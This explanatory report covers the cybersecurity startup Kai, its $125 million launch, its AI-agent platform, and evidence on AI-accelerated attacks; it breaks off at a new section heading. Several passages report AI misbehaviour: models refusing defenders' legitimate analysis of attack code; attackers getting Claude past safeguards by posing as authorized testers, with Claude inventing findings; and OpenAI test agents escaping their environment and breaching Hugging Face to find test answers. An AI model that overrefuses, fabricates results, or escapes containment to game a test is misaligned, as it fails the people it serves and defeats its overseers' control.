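# Kai: the $125 million launch of an AI-agent cybersecurity company, and how its platform works

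## What Kai is and what work it tries to automate

Kai is a cybersecurity company in San Jose, California, founded in 2025 by Galina Antova, the chief executive, and Damiano Bolzoni, the chief technology officer. It worked without publicity until March 10, 2026, when it launched with $125 million in funding and a platform of AI agents that do security work for large companies. In its launch release, Kai (2026) named four main areas for the agents: threat intelligence (collecting information about attackers and their methods), exposure management, detection and response.

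Security work of this kind has two parts. Staff look for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker arrives, and they watch for attackers who are already inside and try to stop them. People still do much of both by hand, and Kai's product is easiest to understand as a replacement for specific tasks they do.

### One vulnerability, by hand

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Suppose a researcher finds one in a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The library's maintainers release a corrected version, and the flaw gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that attackers can also read. The entry has a CVE number that everyone can use to identify the flaw.

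Suppose a company uses the library, mostly without knowing it, because dozens of other programs include it. The company's scanners compare the software on each machine with lists of known flaws and report the library on 3,000 machines. Software composition analysis (SCA) scanners similarly check inside applications for third-party components with known vulnerabilities. Each report of one vulnerability on one asset is called a finding, so this one flaw produces 3,000 findings, which join a queue with everything else the scanners found that week.

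An analyst has to work out which findings matter. Some are wrong. For example, Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the component's main version number, so a scanner that relies on that number reports a flaw that is already fixed. Other findings are accurate but harmless, because no program loads the faulty library or an attacker has no way to reach the machine. Security staff call both kinds false positives. The flaw is dangerous on a web server that uses the faulty library to unpack files from strangers. Analysts also have to consider how flaws combine. A flaw that gives an intruder a limited account on one machine is a minor problem by itself, but a serious one if a second flaw on that machine gives the account administrator rights.

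Precision and recall measure how well a person or machine does this sorting. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 findings are real dangers, and the analyst flags 100 findings, of which 50 are real. Precision is the share of flagged findings that are real dangers, in this case 50 out of 100, or 50%. Recall is the share of real dangers that the analyst flagged, in this case 50 out of 60, or about 83%. The ten missed machines stay open to attack. Either number is easy to raise alone. For example, flagging all 3,000 findings would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 2%.

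The analyst usually cannot repair the machine, because it belongs to someone else. Finding the owner can take longer than assessing the flaw, since inventories go out of date and the person on record may have left. Handing over the work also takes time. N47's *Operating at the speed of AI* (2026), a post by one of Kai's investors, gives the example of a flaw that an application security team discovers and then passes to a separate security operations team with its own tools.

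The next step is remediation, which means removing the vulnerability, usually with a patch, an upgrade or a configuration change. The owner tests the new version in case it breaks something, waits for a time when the machine can go down, and installs it. Somebody should then check that the flaw is gone, but often nobody does. Horizon3.ai, which sells security testing, surveyed 750 security leaders and practitioners in the United States and Europe. *Horizon3.ai Research Reveals Growing Divide Between Security Leaders and Practitioners* reports that only 30% of organizations patch and then test that the risk is gone.

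Investigation is the slowest part. In *Kai delivers preemptive exposure management with Claude*, a case study by Anthropic, whose Claude models Kai uses, Bolzoni said a skilled analyst can thoroughly investigate 10 to 20 vulnerabilities a day. At that rate, our 3,000 findings would take one analyst 150 to 300 working days. The analyst could shorten this by grouping the machines, since one answer often settles a whole group. But Bolzoni also said Kai's customers had millions of findings. At 20 a day, one million would take 50,000 working days, or a year of 250 working days for 200 analysts.

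A backlog forms whenever findings arrive faster than people clear them, even at smaller volumes than these. Ten analysts clear at most 200 investigations a day. If the scanners produce 250 findings a day that need investigation, the queue grows by 50 every working day and reaches 12,500 by the end of the year. Two more analysts would slow the growth but not stop it.

Kai has published a survey on how much of this work people still do by hand. Wakefield Research ran it in June 2026 among 500 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for company security) at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. SecurityInfoWatch reported that 65% said their vulnerability management was at least half manual, and 60% said they needed more than a week to fix a critical vulnerability. Nearly half leave a quarter or more of their known vulnerabilities open for over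 30 days. These figures are only rough, because the executives were estimating and Kai sells a product meant to solve this problem. Still, it is believable that companies automate less as the work gets closer to changing a live system. *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that 55% of the surveyed organizations allow automated discovery of their assets and 49% allow automated ranking of vulnerabilities, but only 32% allow automated fixes without human approval.

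The industry calls this repeated cycle exposure management, or continuous threat exposure management (CTEM). Anthropic describes four steps: identifying exposures, prioritizing them, validating them (checking that an attacker could use them) and remediating them. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, counts five stages. The extra one is usually a first stage of deciding which systems the round will cover. The cycle has to repeat because researchers keep publishing flaws and companies keep changing their machines. According to the case study, every phase was meant for people to carry out, so any phase that waits for a person delays the rest and leaves the flaw usable in the meantime. Kai's stated goal is to run every phase without waiting for a person.

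### Attacks in progress

The second stream of work deals with attackers who get in anyway, through an unpublished flaw or with a stolen password.

The work starts from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections, programs starting and files opening. Detection rules pick suspicious patterns out of the logs and raise alerts, which analysts in a security operations center (SOC) go through. Suppose an alert comes in at two in the morning because an accountant's login came from a country where the company has no office, and five minutes later the same account opened files on 40 servers. The accountant may be traveling and running a report, or someone else may have her password. To find out, an analyst pulls records from the login system, her laptop and the file servers, puts the events in order, and looks for other machines the account has touched.

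If the attack is real, the next job, before any repairs, is containment, which means stopping the attack while it is under way, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a password. A mistake does immediate harm, since revoking an innocent accountant's password at the end of the quarter stops her work. But waiting to be sure gives the intruder more time.

Kai wants its agents to do this job too. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Kai raises $125M to build agent-driven AI security platform* (2026), the agents take in data from networks, cloud services, devices and other security tools. When something looks suspicious, they investigate related signals and map the sequence of events. They can then isolate machines, revoke credentials or start extra monitoring, acting through the customer's existing security products.

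The two streams overlap in several places. When a flaw has no patch yet, security staff can write a detection rule that raises an alert if someone tries to exploit the flaw. A good report on one criminal group's methods helps staff decide both which flaws to fix first and what to look for in the logs. Connections like these are part of Kai's argument for putting everything on one platform.

Both kinds of work take place in two different settings, information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT includes laptops, servers, email and cloud services, while OT means the computers that run physical equipment in places such as factories, pipelines and power plants. Restarting an office laptop to install a patch takes a few minutes, but restarting a controller in a chemical plant can halt production, and disconnecting it from the network mid-process may be dangerous. Methods that work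 in an office are therefore hard to apply to OT. Both of Kai's founders came from OT security companies, and *Kai Emerges From Stealth With $125M in Funding for AI Platform* described the new platform as an attempt to bridge the two settings.

### Scripts, assistants and agents

Companies were automating parts of this work long before language models existed, usually with scripts, which follow rules that somebody wrote in advance. For example, a script might open a ticket for the payments team if a finding has a severity score above 9 and the machine belongs to the payments group. A script is cheap to run, fast, and does the same thing every time. But if the inventory lists no owner for the machine and the script's author didn't plan for that case, the script fails or the ticket reaches no one, and a person has to sort it out.

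A chatbot handles gaps and messy text better. An analyst can paste in the finding and get back an explanation of the flaw, suggestions about where to look for the owner, and a draft ticket. She still has to find the owner, decide what to do and send the ticket herself. She may get through more than 20 findings a day this way, but she can still clear the queue only as fast as she can read the replies. N47 is referring to this arrangement when it contrasts Kai with a "copilot" added alongside an unchanged workflow.

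An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, uses software tools and acts on the results. Given the machine that has no owner, an agent might search the deployment records for whoever last installed software on it and find that this person has left the company. It might then look up who took over that person's other servers, open a ticket for them, and scan the machine again once they close the ticket. Unlike a script, which follows steps written in advance, the agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. It also carries out the steps itself, which a chatbot does not do. *Role of Agentic Platforms in Cybersecurity and Vulnerability Management*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, lists the components as planning, memory, verification, tool integration and autonomous execution.

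Rollings of Zafran, another security company, similarly recalled on EM360Tech's podcast *The Security Strategist* that vulnerability management began as manual work, then became automated, and is now becoming autonomous. In the automated phase, teams set rigid rules for who owned a flaw and how to fix it, while in the autonomous phase agents work that out case by case from the data.

Companies also differ in how much they let agents do without permission. The Hacker News (2026) described a setup for exposure management in which agents continuously pass tasks to each other while a human makes the final decision. Kai has publicly described a more autonomous system. Bolzoni told Anthropic that Kai uses language models "as a fully autonomous system rather than as a chatbot". The model still runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that prepares the model's input, checks its output and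 controls what it can do.

### The jobs Kai gives its agents

The most detailed list of these jobs is in CybersecTools, an online directory of security products. It matches the shorter list that Kovacs gave almost item for item. Most of the jobs belong to the first stream, before any attack. There Kai offers agents that

- investigate scanner findings, throw out the false positives, trace the paths an attacker could take and write out the steps of a fix;
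- do similar work on applications, where the findings come from SCA and from static analysis (SAST, a search of the source code for mistakes), and plan the fix that disturbs the application least;
- work out who owns each machine;
- find "shadow IT", the equipment that staff have connected without going through the IT department, in offices and in industrial plants;
- estimate an asset's risk from its software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of the components in a piece of software, without waiting for the next batch of scans to finish;
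- replace the broad access permissions that programs often have with narrow ones, so that an intruder who takes over one program gains less.

Kai has added to this stream since the launch. According to SecurityInfoWatch, its Auto Remediation feature sorts confirmed findings into those the platform can fix itself and those that need a person. For the second group, it prepares a plan and stages the change, which leaves the technical team less to do. In November, Kai (2026) announced external attack surface management, which brings together internal weaknesses and those an outsider could find from the internet.

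The list for attacks in progress is shorter. Kai's agents match known threats to the customer's machines, write and tune detection rules, and reduce the number of false alarms that reach the SOC. They also investigate and contain attacks, as SiliconANGLE described. Containment is missing from both CybersecTools' list and Kovacs's. However, Kai's launch release names response as one of the platform's main areas, and *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026) did the same eight months later.

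A few jobs serve both streams. The agents read threat intelligence reports and link each one to the machines, applications and vulnerabilities it concerns. They also do threat modeling, which means working out how an attacker might proceed and which defenses would stop the attack, and they compare the result with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The more routine jobs are checking the evidence a company keeps to show that it complies with regulations, and going through each day's logs and moving whatever has no security use to cheaper storage.

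## The founders, the investors and the $125 million

Kai was selling its agents before the public knew it existed. Startups call this period stealth. The company hires, builds and sells in private until it chooses to launch, which gives competitors less time to respond. The secrecy is rarely complete, and HumanX's *Galina Antova*, a biography apparently from early 2025, described Antova as running an unnamed AI security company "in stealth". Still, because of this secrecy, nearly everything public about Kai's first year comes from Kai or from people who own part of it.

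### The round

Startups usually fund their early years by selling shares to investors in rounds. The seed round pays for a small team and a first version of the product. Series A, the next round, is usually larger and tends to follow some sign that customers will buy. Kai's $125 million is the total of both rounds, according to Kovacs, and Cybercrime Magazine's *Kai* (2026) attributes the same description to The Wall Street Journal. The money therefore did not necessarily all arrive in March 2026. N47 calls its stake an "inception-stage investment", which probably means part of the total was invested in 2025.

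Kai has not published the split between the two rounds. A larger seed round would mean that investors committed more of the money on the strength of the founders alone, before seeing a product and some customers.

Evolution Equity Partners led the financing. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others join on those terms. F4 Fund's profile describes Evolution as a venture capital firm specializing in cybersecurity, founded in 2008 by Richard Seewald and Dennis Smith. N47 also took part, as did "strategic investors" whom Kai did not name. A strategic investor is usually an operating company that wants more than a financial return, such as early access to the technology. Such investors sometimes become customers, and a sale to a part-owner is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated company. Kai hasn't disclosed whether any of its customers are investors.

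Evolution and N47 gave different reasons for investing. In Kai's launch release, Evolution's Seewald focused on the product. He argued that AI lets attackers automate attacks that humans can't match alone, and that Kai closes the gap by having agents decide what to do first and then do it. N47 focused mostly on Antova, having invested in her previous company, Claroty, and watched her build it. N47 wrote that it "knew they would build an incredible product" and that the only open question was whether the timing and the customers' need were right.

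N47 has first-hand knowledge of how Antova works, which most investors in a new company lack. It gives much less evidence about whether the product works. In its post, N47 claims that processes that once took months now finish in minutes, but it names no customer or process. The post's sentence about Kai's large customers and "impressive pipeline" matches Kai's own release almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation.

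Kai plans to spend the money on sales and marketing, AI research, and scaling the platform to handle more customers. It gave no breakdown.

Kai's release, N47's post and the launch coverage don't give a valuation, which is the worth of the whole company at the price investors paid for their shares. The startup database Dealroom lists $500 million, which is what Kai would be worth, counting the new money, if investors paid $125 million for a quarter of it. Because the figure is exactly four times the amount raised, it may just be an estimate based on that assumption.

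Without a first-hand source, the $500 million is a guess, and other assumptions give quite different answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Sail Research, which builds computing infrastructure for AI agents, left stealth with $80 million in seed and Series A money at a $450 million valuation. If that valuation includes the new money and all the investors paid the same price, they bought about 18% of Sail. If Kai's investors bought the same share, Kai would be worth about $700 million. Seed investors usually pay less per share than Series A investors, which makes any estimate from a combined total even less reliable.

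### The founders' earlier companies

Antova worked for IBM in Canada and then became global head of industrial security services at Siemens. According to Dark Reading's *Galina Antova*, her job there included running a security operations center that served operators of industrial control systems. So she has managed people doing some of the work Kai wants agents to do.

Antova co-founded Claroty, which specializes in OT security, in 2015. IMD's *Galina Antova*, a profile from the Swiss business school where she took her MBA, reports that Claroty has more than 500 employees, hundreds of customers and $635 million in funding. HumanX puts the funding at $740 million, and Kai's release calls Claroty a $3 billion company. Antova was its chief business development officer, so this record is mainly evidence that she can help sell security to industrial companies, which are cautious buyers. HumanX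 lists her as a member of Claroty's board, which could become awkward if she still holds the seat and Kai's industrial products start to compete with Claroty's.

Claroty's market also explains why Kai wants to cover offices and plants together. Antova told IMD that industrial systems stay in use for 30 or 40 years, so their built-in security is always out of date. Their owners have good reasons to connect them to the cloud, for instance to predict when a multimillion-dollar turbine will need maintenance, but a badly secured connection gives attackers a way in. An attack can therefore start in the office network and reach the turbine, and a security team that monitors only one of them will miss part of it.

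Bolzoni co-founded SecurityMatters, a Dutch company that monitored industrial networks for threats, in 2009. ForeScout Technologies, an American security company, bought it in November 2018. By then, SecurityMatters had about 80 employees and had raised only $5 million, according to CTech's *Israeli Cybersecurity Company ForeScout Buys SecurityMatters* (2018).

ForeScout (2018) announced a price of about $113 million in cash, "subject to customary adjustments". Its *Unaudited Pro Forma Condensed Combined Financial Information*, a set of accounts it prepared after the deal closed, lists the price as $109.3 million after those adjustments. ForeScout also placed $6.2 million with a third party for one unnamed SecurityMatters employee, who would receive the money after one and two years if they stayed. ForeScout treated this as pay for future work and left it out of the price.

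According to the same accounts, SecurityMatters had revenue of $4.7 million in 2017, so ForeScout paid about 23 times that year's sales. In the first half of 2018, SecurityMatters had revenue of $1.9 million and lost $2.8 million. ForeScout valued the technology at $13.3 million and the customer relationships at $6.2 million. It recorded $92.3 million as goodwill, the part of the price that exceeded the value of everything it could identify separately, and attributed most of this to the benefits it expected from building the technology into its own products.

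Bolzoni helped build something on very little money that a larger company badly wanted. He has less of a record of selling at scale. Kai has raised more than ForeScout paid for SecurityMatters, and its investors will presumably want it to become a much larger business.

His experience is relevant to some parts of Kai's product. Someone who has spent years monitoring industrial networks knows what normal traffic looks like in a plant and which machines nobody should touch while they are running. But SecurityMatters watched for threats, while Kai also promises to act on them, using language models that did not exist in 2018. For that part, Kai points to its "PhD- and postdoctoral-level AI researchers", whom the release does not name.

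### What Kai had sold by March 2026

Kai's release gives one measure of early sales, bookings, but words it in two ways. Kai claims "seven-figure bookings in its first 10 months" under the headline and "more than seven figures in bookings" in the text below. The ten months run from the first line of code, which suggests that programming began in about May 2025.

Kai's bookings, the total value of the contracts its customers have signed, are much more likely to be between $1 million and $10 million than above that range. "More than seven figures" literally means at least $10 million, but people often use it loosely to mean "more than a million", and a company with $10 million in contracts would have every reason to put "eight-figure" under its headline. SiliconANGLE repeated only the "more than seven figures" wording, so its readers could easily have assumed the higher amount.

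Even in the lower range, the figure could fit quite different companies. Kai listed customers in energy, pharmaceuticals, automotive and hospitality. If it had one customer in each industry, the average contract would be worth $250,000 to $2.5 million. The funding would be 12.5 to 125 times the bookings, so the investors were paying mainly for sales that Kai had yet to make.

Bookings also rise before revenue, because a company records revenue only as it delivers the service. If a customer signed a three-year, $1.8 million contract with Kai in February 2026, Kai's bookings would immediately rise by the full amount, but it would record only $50,000 of revenue a month. If the customer paid for the first year in advance, Kai would receive $600,000 in cash and record the part it had not yet earned as deferred revenue. At the end of June 2018, for example, SecurityMatters had $4.1 million in deferred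 revenue, more than twice its revenue for the previous six months.

So Kai could truthfully report seven-figure bookings even if its revenue to date was well below $1 million. It did not publish its revenue, contract lengths, or whether customers could cancel early. Those details would show whether customers had committed to the platform or were paying to try it.

Kai did not name its customers, though it described some as Fortune 500 companies. This is common in security, because a company that reveals its defenses helps attackers plan around them. But it means outsiders can't ask the customers how the product performed.

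### Chevron's program

The release does name one large company, Chevron, as evidence of progress in the energy sector. Kai completed the Catalyst Program of Chevron Technology Ventures, the oil company's venture capital arm, and met every milestone.

Chevron (2017) set up the program to help young companies develop technology useful to the oil and gas industry, including software. It expected entrants to be past the seed stage and planning to raise more money soon, but the program has since taken on younger companies. In *Key Insights From Chevron Technology Ventures on Its 25-Year Journey*, an interview in the oil industry journal JPT, the venture arm's president, Jim Gable, said some entrants are "no more than an idea". He said Chevron might give a company $100,000 to $300,000 to reach milestones that would prepare it for a venture capital round. These could be technical milestones or business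 ones, such as forming the company or finding an interested potential customer.

Finishing the program therefore shows that Chevron thought Kai worth some time and that Kai did what the two companies had agreed. Kai goes further in its release, presenting the milestones as support for the platform's "ability to deliver measurable outcomes" in a demanding environment. That might be right, but it depends on the milestones, which Kai didn't publish. A milestone such as forming a company wouldn't be evidence of how well Kai's agents find vulnerabilities.

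Completing the program does not make Chevron a customer, either. Gable told JPT that Chevron had tried out technology from around 80% of the more than 140 companies it had invested in, and that roughly half of those became suppliers "to some degree". That is about 40% of the total. The figure covers Chevron's investments in general and may not hold for Catalyst graduates, but it suggests that many promising startups never sell to Chevron. Gable also said that Catalyst funding can be "dilutive", meaning Chevron receives a share of the company. Chevron could therefore be one of Kai's unnamed strategic investors, though Kai's release does not mention a stake.

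### From the launch to December 2026

In the months after the March launch, Kai hired Alfredo Hickman as CISO and then Nick Degnan as chief revenue officer, in charge of sales, partnerships and customer support. Degnan had held the same post at two other security companies, AppOmni and Axonius, according to CIO Influence's *Kai Names Nick Degnan Chief Revenue Officer*. In July, Kai published its survey of CISOs and promoted its new Auto Remediation feature, as SecurityInfoWatch reported. It added external attack surface management in November. By then Kai was also selling through partners, which are typically resellers and service firms that already have large companies as clients. Antova told Alspach that the partners' response had been "phenomenal" and that adoption was faster than in her early years at Claroty because demand was growing and partners were more knowledgeable. The article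 gives no sales figures, and the only one Kai has published is from March. Alspach's November 16 account of Kai's funding also mentions only the original $125 million, so Kai had probably not announced another round by then.

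## How much AI has sped up attacks

Kai's case for replacing people with agents depends on speed. If attackers using AI can break in within hours, a team whose analysts each investigate 20 findings a day can't keep up. Attackers have become much faster at exploiting new vulnerabilities, but most of that change came before AI agents were any good at hacking. A small number of real intrusions in which AI did most of the work are better evidence for Kai's argument.

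### Time-to-exploit and the exposure window

The usual measure of attackers' speed is time-to-exploit, the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, averages this over flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated the mean for 2025 at -7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

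If attackers start using a flaw seven days before the vendor releases a patch, and a company installs the patch eight days after its release, the company is exposed for 15 days. If Kai's agents installed the patch the moment it came out, they would remove the last eight days of exposure but not the first seven. An intruder who got in during those seven days would also still be inside, because a patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anyone who has already used it.

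Slower companies have more to gain from faster patching. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. In our example, a company that took 43 days would be exposed for 50 days, and instant patching would remove 86% of that time. This estimate is rough because it adds Verizon's median to Mandiant's mean. But many companies are slow enough for faster patching to matter, including the 60% in Kai's own survey that needed more than a week to fix a critical flaw.

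During the first seven days, a company needs other protection. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a Mandiant guide, Czarniak (2026) advises companies to assume that attackers will exploit something, keep administrative systems off the open internet, filter malformed traffic before it reaches an application, and divide the internal network so that an intruder can't get far. Kai's attack surface management and its detection agents could help in this period. The -7 figure is a stronger argument for those products than for Auto Remediation.

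### What the mean hides

A mean of -7 days can result from very different situations. If attackers first exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be -7, but a company that patched within two days would be in time for nine of the ten. If attackers first exploited all ten a week before the patch, the mean would also be -7, but no company could patch any of them in time.

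This problem affects the 2023 figures. Mandiant's mean that year was 5 days after the patch, but Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers had exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in the sample, or 70%, as zero-days, meaning before a patch existed. Kutscher gives no median for 2025, so it's hard to know how typical a week's head start is. The choice of average also makes a big difference in a related series from the security company Rapid7. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 for the time flaws take to reach the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

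Time-to-exploit also records only the first known attack anywhere in the world, and most companies are not the first victim. For example, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more did so afterward, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A company that the first two groups did not attack could still have protected itself from the other three by patching quickly.

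Finally, the mean leaves out every flaw that nobody exploits, which is nearly all of them. According to Rapid7, attackers exploited 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. A security team that could identify those flaws would have far fewer to fix urgently, so Kai's ability to rank findings may matter more than its speed at fixing them.

### How much of this is due to AI

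Mandiant's mean was 63 days in 2018 and 32 days in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 5 days in 2023, -1 in 2024 and -7 in 2025. So 58 days of the 70-day drop had happened by 2023, when language models could do little hacking on their own. Kutscher mentions malware that queries language models while it runs, but says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures.

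Verizon was less careful in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), its press release for the same yearly study. The release claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to "mere hours", but offers no measurement for this. The study covers November 2024 to October 2025, and both the release and Help Net Security point out that this was before the recent jump in what models can do. Help Net Security blames slow patching instead. The organizations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier.

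The study's most useful finding for judging Kai is that 31% of breaches began with a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. For the first time, more breaches began this way than with stolen credentials. Mandiant's figure for its own investigations is close, at 32%. Even perfect, instant patching would therefore not block the initial entry in about 69 of every 100 breaches. If attackers got in before a patch was available in a third of the remaining 31, patching could prevent about 21. Patching would also do some good after a break-in, since intruders use unpatched flaws to move around inside.

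According to Mandiant, when one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, the median time to the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. AI isn't needed to explain the change, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware as part of the original infection. No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, but the second group may take a while to use its access. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed before anyone began working on the machine by hand. That is enough time for a person to act, but only if someone sees the alert and takes it seriously.

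### The 2025 espionage campaign

The first well-documented case of AI running most of an attack dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a "handful" of successful intrusions. The operators had presented the work to Claude as authorized security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

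In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At ten minutes for every four hours, one operator could supervise 24 jobs at once. This is the case's strongest support for Kai's premise, because the number of skilled people an attacker employs used to limit how many targets it could attack. However, Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. The report doesn't describe how the victims responded, so the case can't show whether a well-run human team would have been too slow.

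Many similar attacks may have gone unnoticed. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught this one only because the attackers used its platform, where its staff look for abuse. No AI company is watching when an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines. Cisco Talos has since described a criminal group that used AI tools throughout intrusions into web servers in 2026.

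A broader Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although the researchers note that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare for attacks, chiefly by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which is where a defender's response time matters most. The sample isn't random because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

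### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend, with no sign that a person was directing them.

Hugging Face's defense also relied on AI. A language model that sorts its security signals flagged the intrusion, and analysis agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had touched and which activity was a decoy. The agents took hours to do a job that Hugging Face estimates would normally take days. One of the company's fixes was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alarm had reached people too slowly that weekend. Kai describes a similar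 situation in its marketing.

On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to the newsletter of SANS (2026), a security training organization. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could turn flaws into working attacks. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. The case is strong evidence of what agents can do to a real company, but because criminals weren't behind it, it doesn't show how often they use agents this way.

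Safety filters on commercial models hindered the defenders, a problem that matters to any company building on those models. To analyze an attack, Hugging Face had to feed a model large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

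Kai uses Claude, so it could face the same refusals during a customer's emergency. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic program that lets verified defenders keep using its models for work that might otherwise look suspicious. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar program after the breach. Defenders would presumably want to enroll and test a backup model before an attack starts.

### PHP2Shell

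In October 2026, many people expected AI to cause a much larger disaster. In 2024, researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that a team called Calif then built working attacks with some help from AI and told PHP's maintainers. On October 21, the maintainers released patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell.

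Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first exploitation attempts to October 17, a time-to-exploit of -4 days, and reported mass activity soon after the patches came out. On about October 26, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful exploitation but no wave of hacked sites. Around the same time, the security analyst Sanabria wrote that he had seen evidence of exploitation on decoy servers but of no actual breach. He thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were very hard to exploit, that the attack code in circulation didn't seem to work, and that the teams with working versions had kept them private.

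Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, linked the flaws to a campaign by Chinese hackers that hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network tied to the US government. The campaign was serious, but it was targeted and not the mass exploitation people had feared. On October 30, Whittaker still judged that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that researchers disclosed another flaw in November that reopened the same route. People were still arguing about whether the industry had overreacted when Irei (2026) took up the question in *PHP2Shell postmortem* on December 3.

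PHP2Shell supports only part of Kai's premise. AI helped turn seemingly harmless bugs into an emergency, so a company can't assume that a flaw it once dismissed will stay harmless. But criminals with AI apparently failed to reproduce Calif's work in the first week or so, when it would have been most valuable to them. Some defenders also moved very quickly without Kai. WordPress.com had protected all of the many sites it hosts by the day the patches came out, according to *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026). A host that controls every server can do that much more easily than a manufacturer with PHP embedded in old equipment.

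### Antova's forecast

Antova told Alspach in a November interview that many AI attacks are "extremely noisy", because AI attackers try to overwhelm the defenses rather than avoid notice. The Hugging Face log fits this description, and so does the 2025 campaign, in which Claude made several requests per second and the sustained activity eventually gave the attackers away.

But defenders mostly learn about the attacks they notice, so any vendor's experience will leave out the quiet ones. Mandiant found that the median intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11, and that the median for espionage was 122 days. Guru and colleagues also found that the highest-risk users of Claude were "not always the loudest", though they measured behavior on Anthropic's platform, not noise inside a victim's network. AI attackers may be noisy now only because few defenders catch them when they are.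 If products like Kai's get good at catching noisy agents, attackers will have a reason to build quieter ones.

She also claimed that advances in AI would probably give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months, between November 2027 and May 2028. She accepted that attackers are ahead for now, and made the forecast conditional on organizations investing in faster defense, which is the kind she sells. She also spoke of "bumpy times in the next couple of years", a slightly longer timetable, and called critical infrastructure an "Achilles heel".

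One reasonable argument for her view is that defenders can search their own software with the best models before attackers get them. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain critical software, and added 150 more organizations in June. It also describes a British government test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenses. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the result is a weak guide to what attackers will be able to do in 2028, but it suggests that good defenses still make a difference. Software makers are already fixing very large numbers of flaws. Oracle's July update alone fixed more than 1,400, and one expert in SANS's newsletter expected the surge to ease eventually.

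The main difficulty is that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed. Just Security notes that attackers have historically found and exploited flaws faster than defenders could patch them. Attackers can also use AI to work out what each new patch repairs, so a surge of patches gives them more ways into companies that are slow to install them. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when PHP2Shell arrived, and the industrial systems that Antova knows best stay in use for decades.

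Companies that can patch almost everything automatically could plausibly gain an advantage on her timetable. A permanent advantage for defenders in general seems implausible, because attackers will keep getting better models and programmers will keep introducing new flaws. If she is right, Mandiant's mean should rise back above zero by 2028, and fewer than 31% of breaches should begin with a vulnerability.

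## How Kai takes in data and uses language models

Kai's platform works on top of the security tools a company already has, so it starts by collecting data from those tools and converting it into a form that agents can use. Ordinary software does much of this without AI, and Claude handles the parts that fixed rules handle badly.

### From raw data to the model

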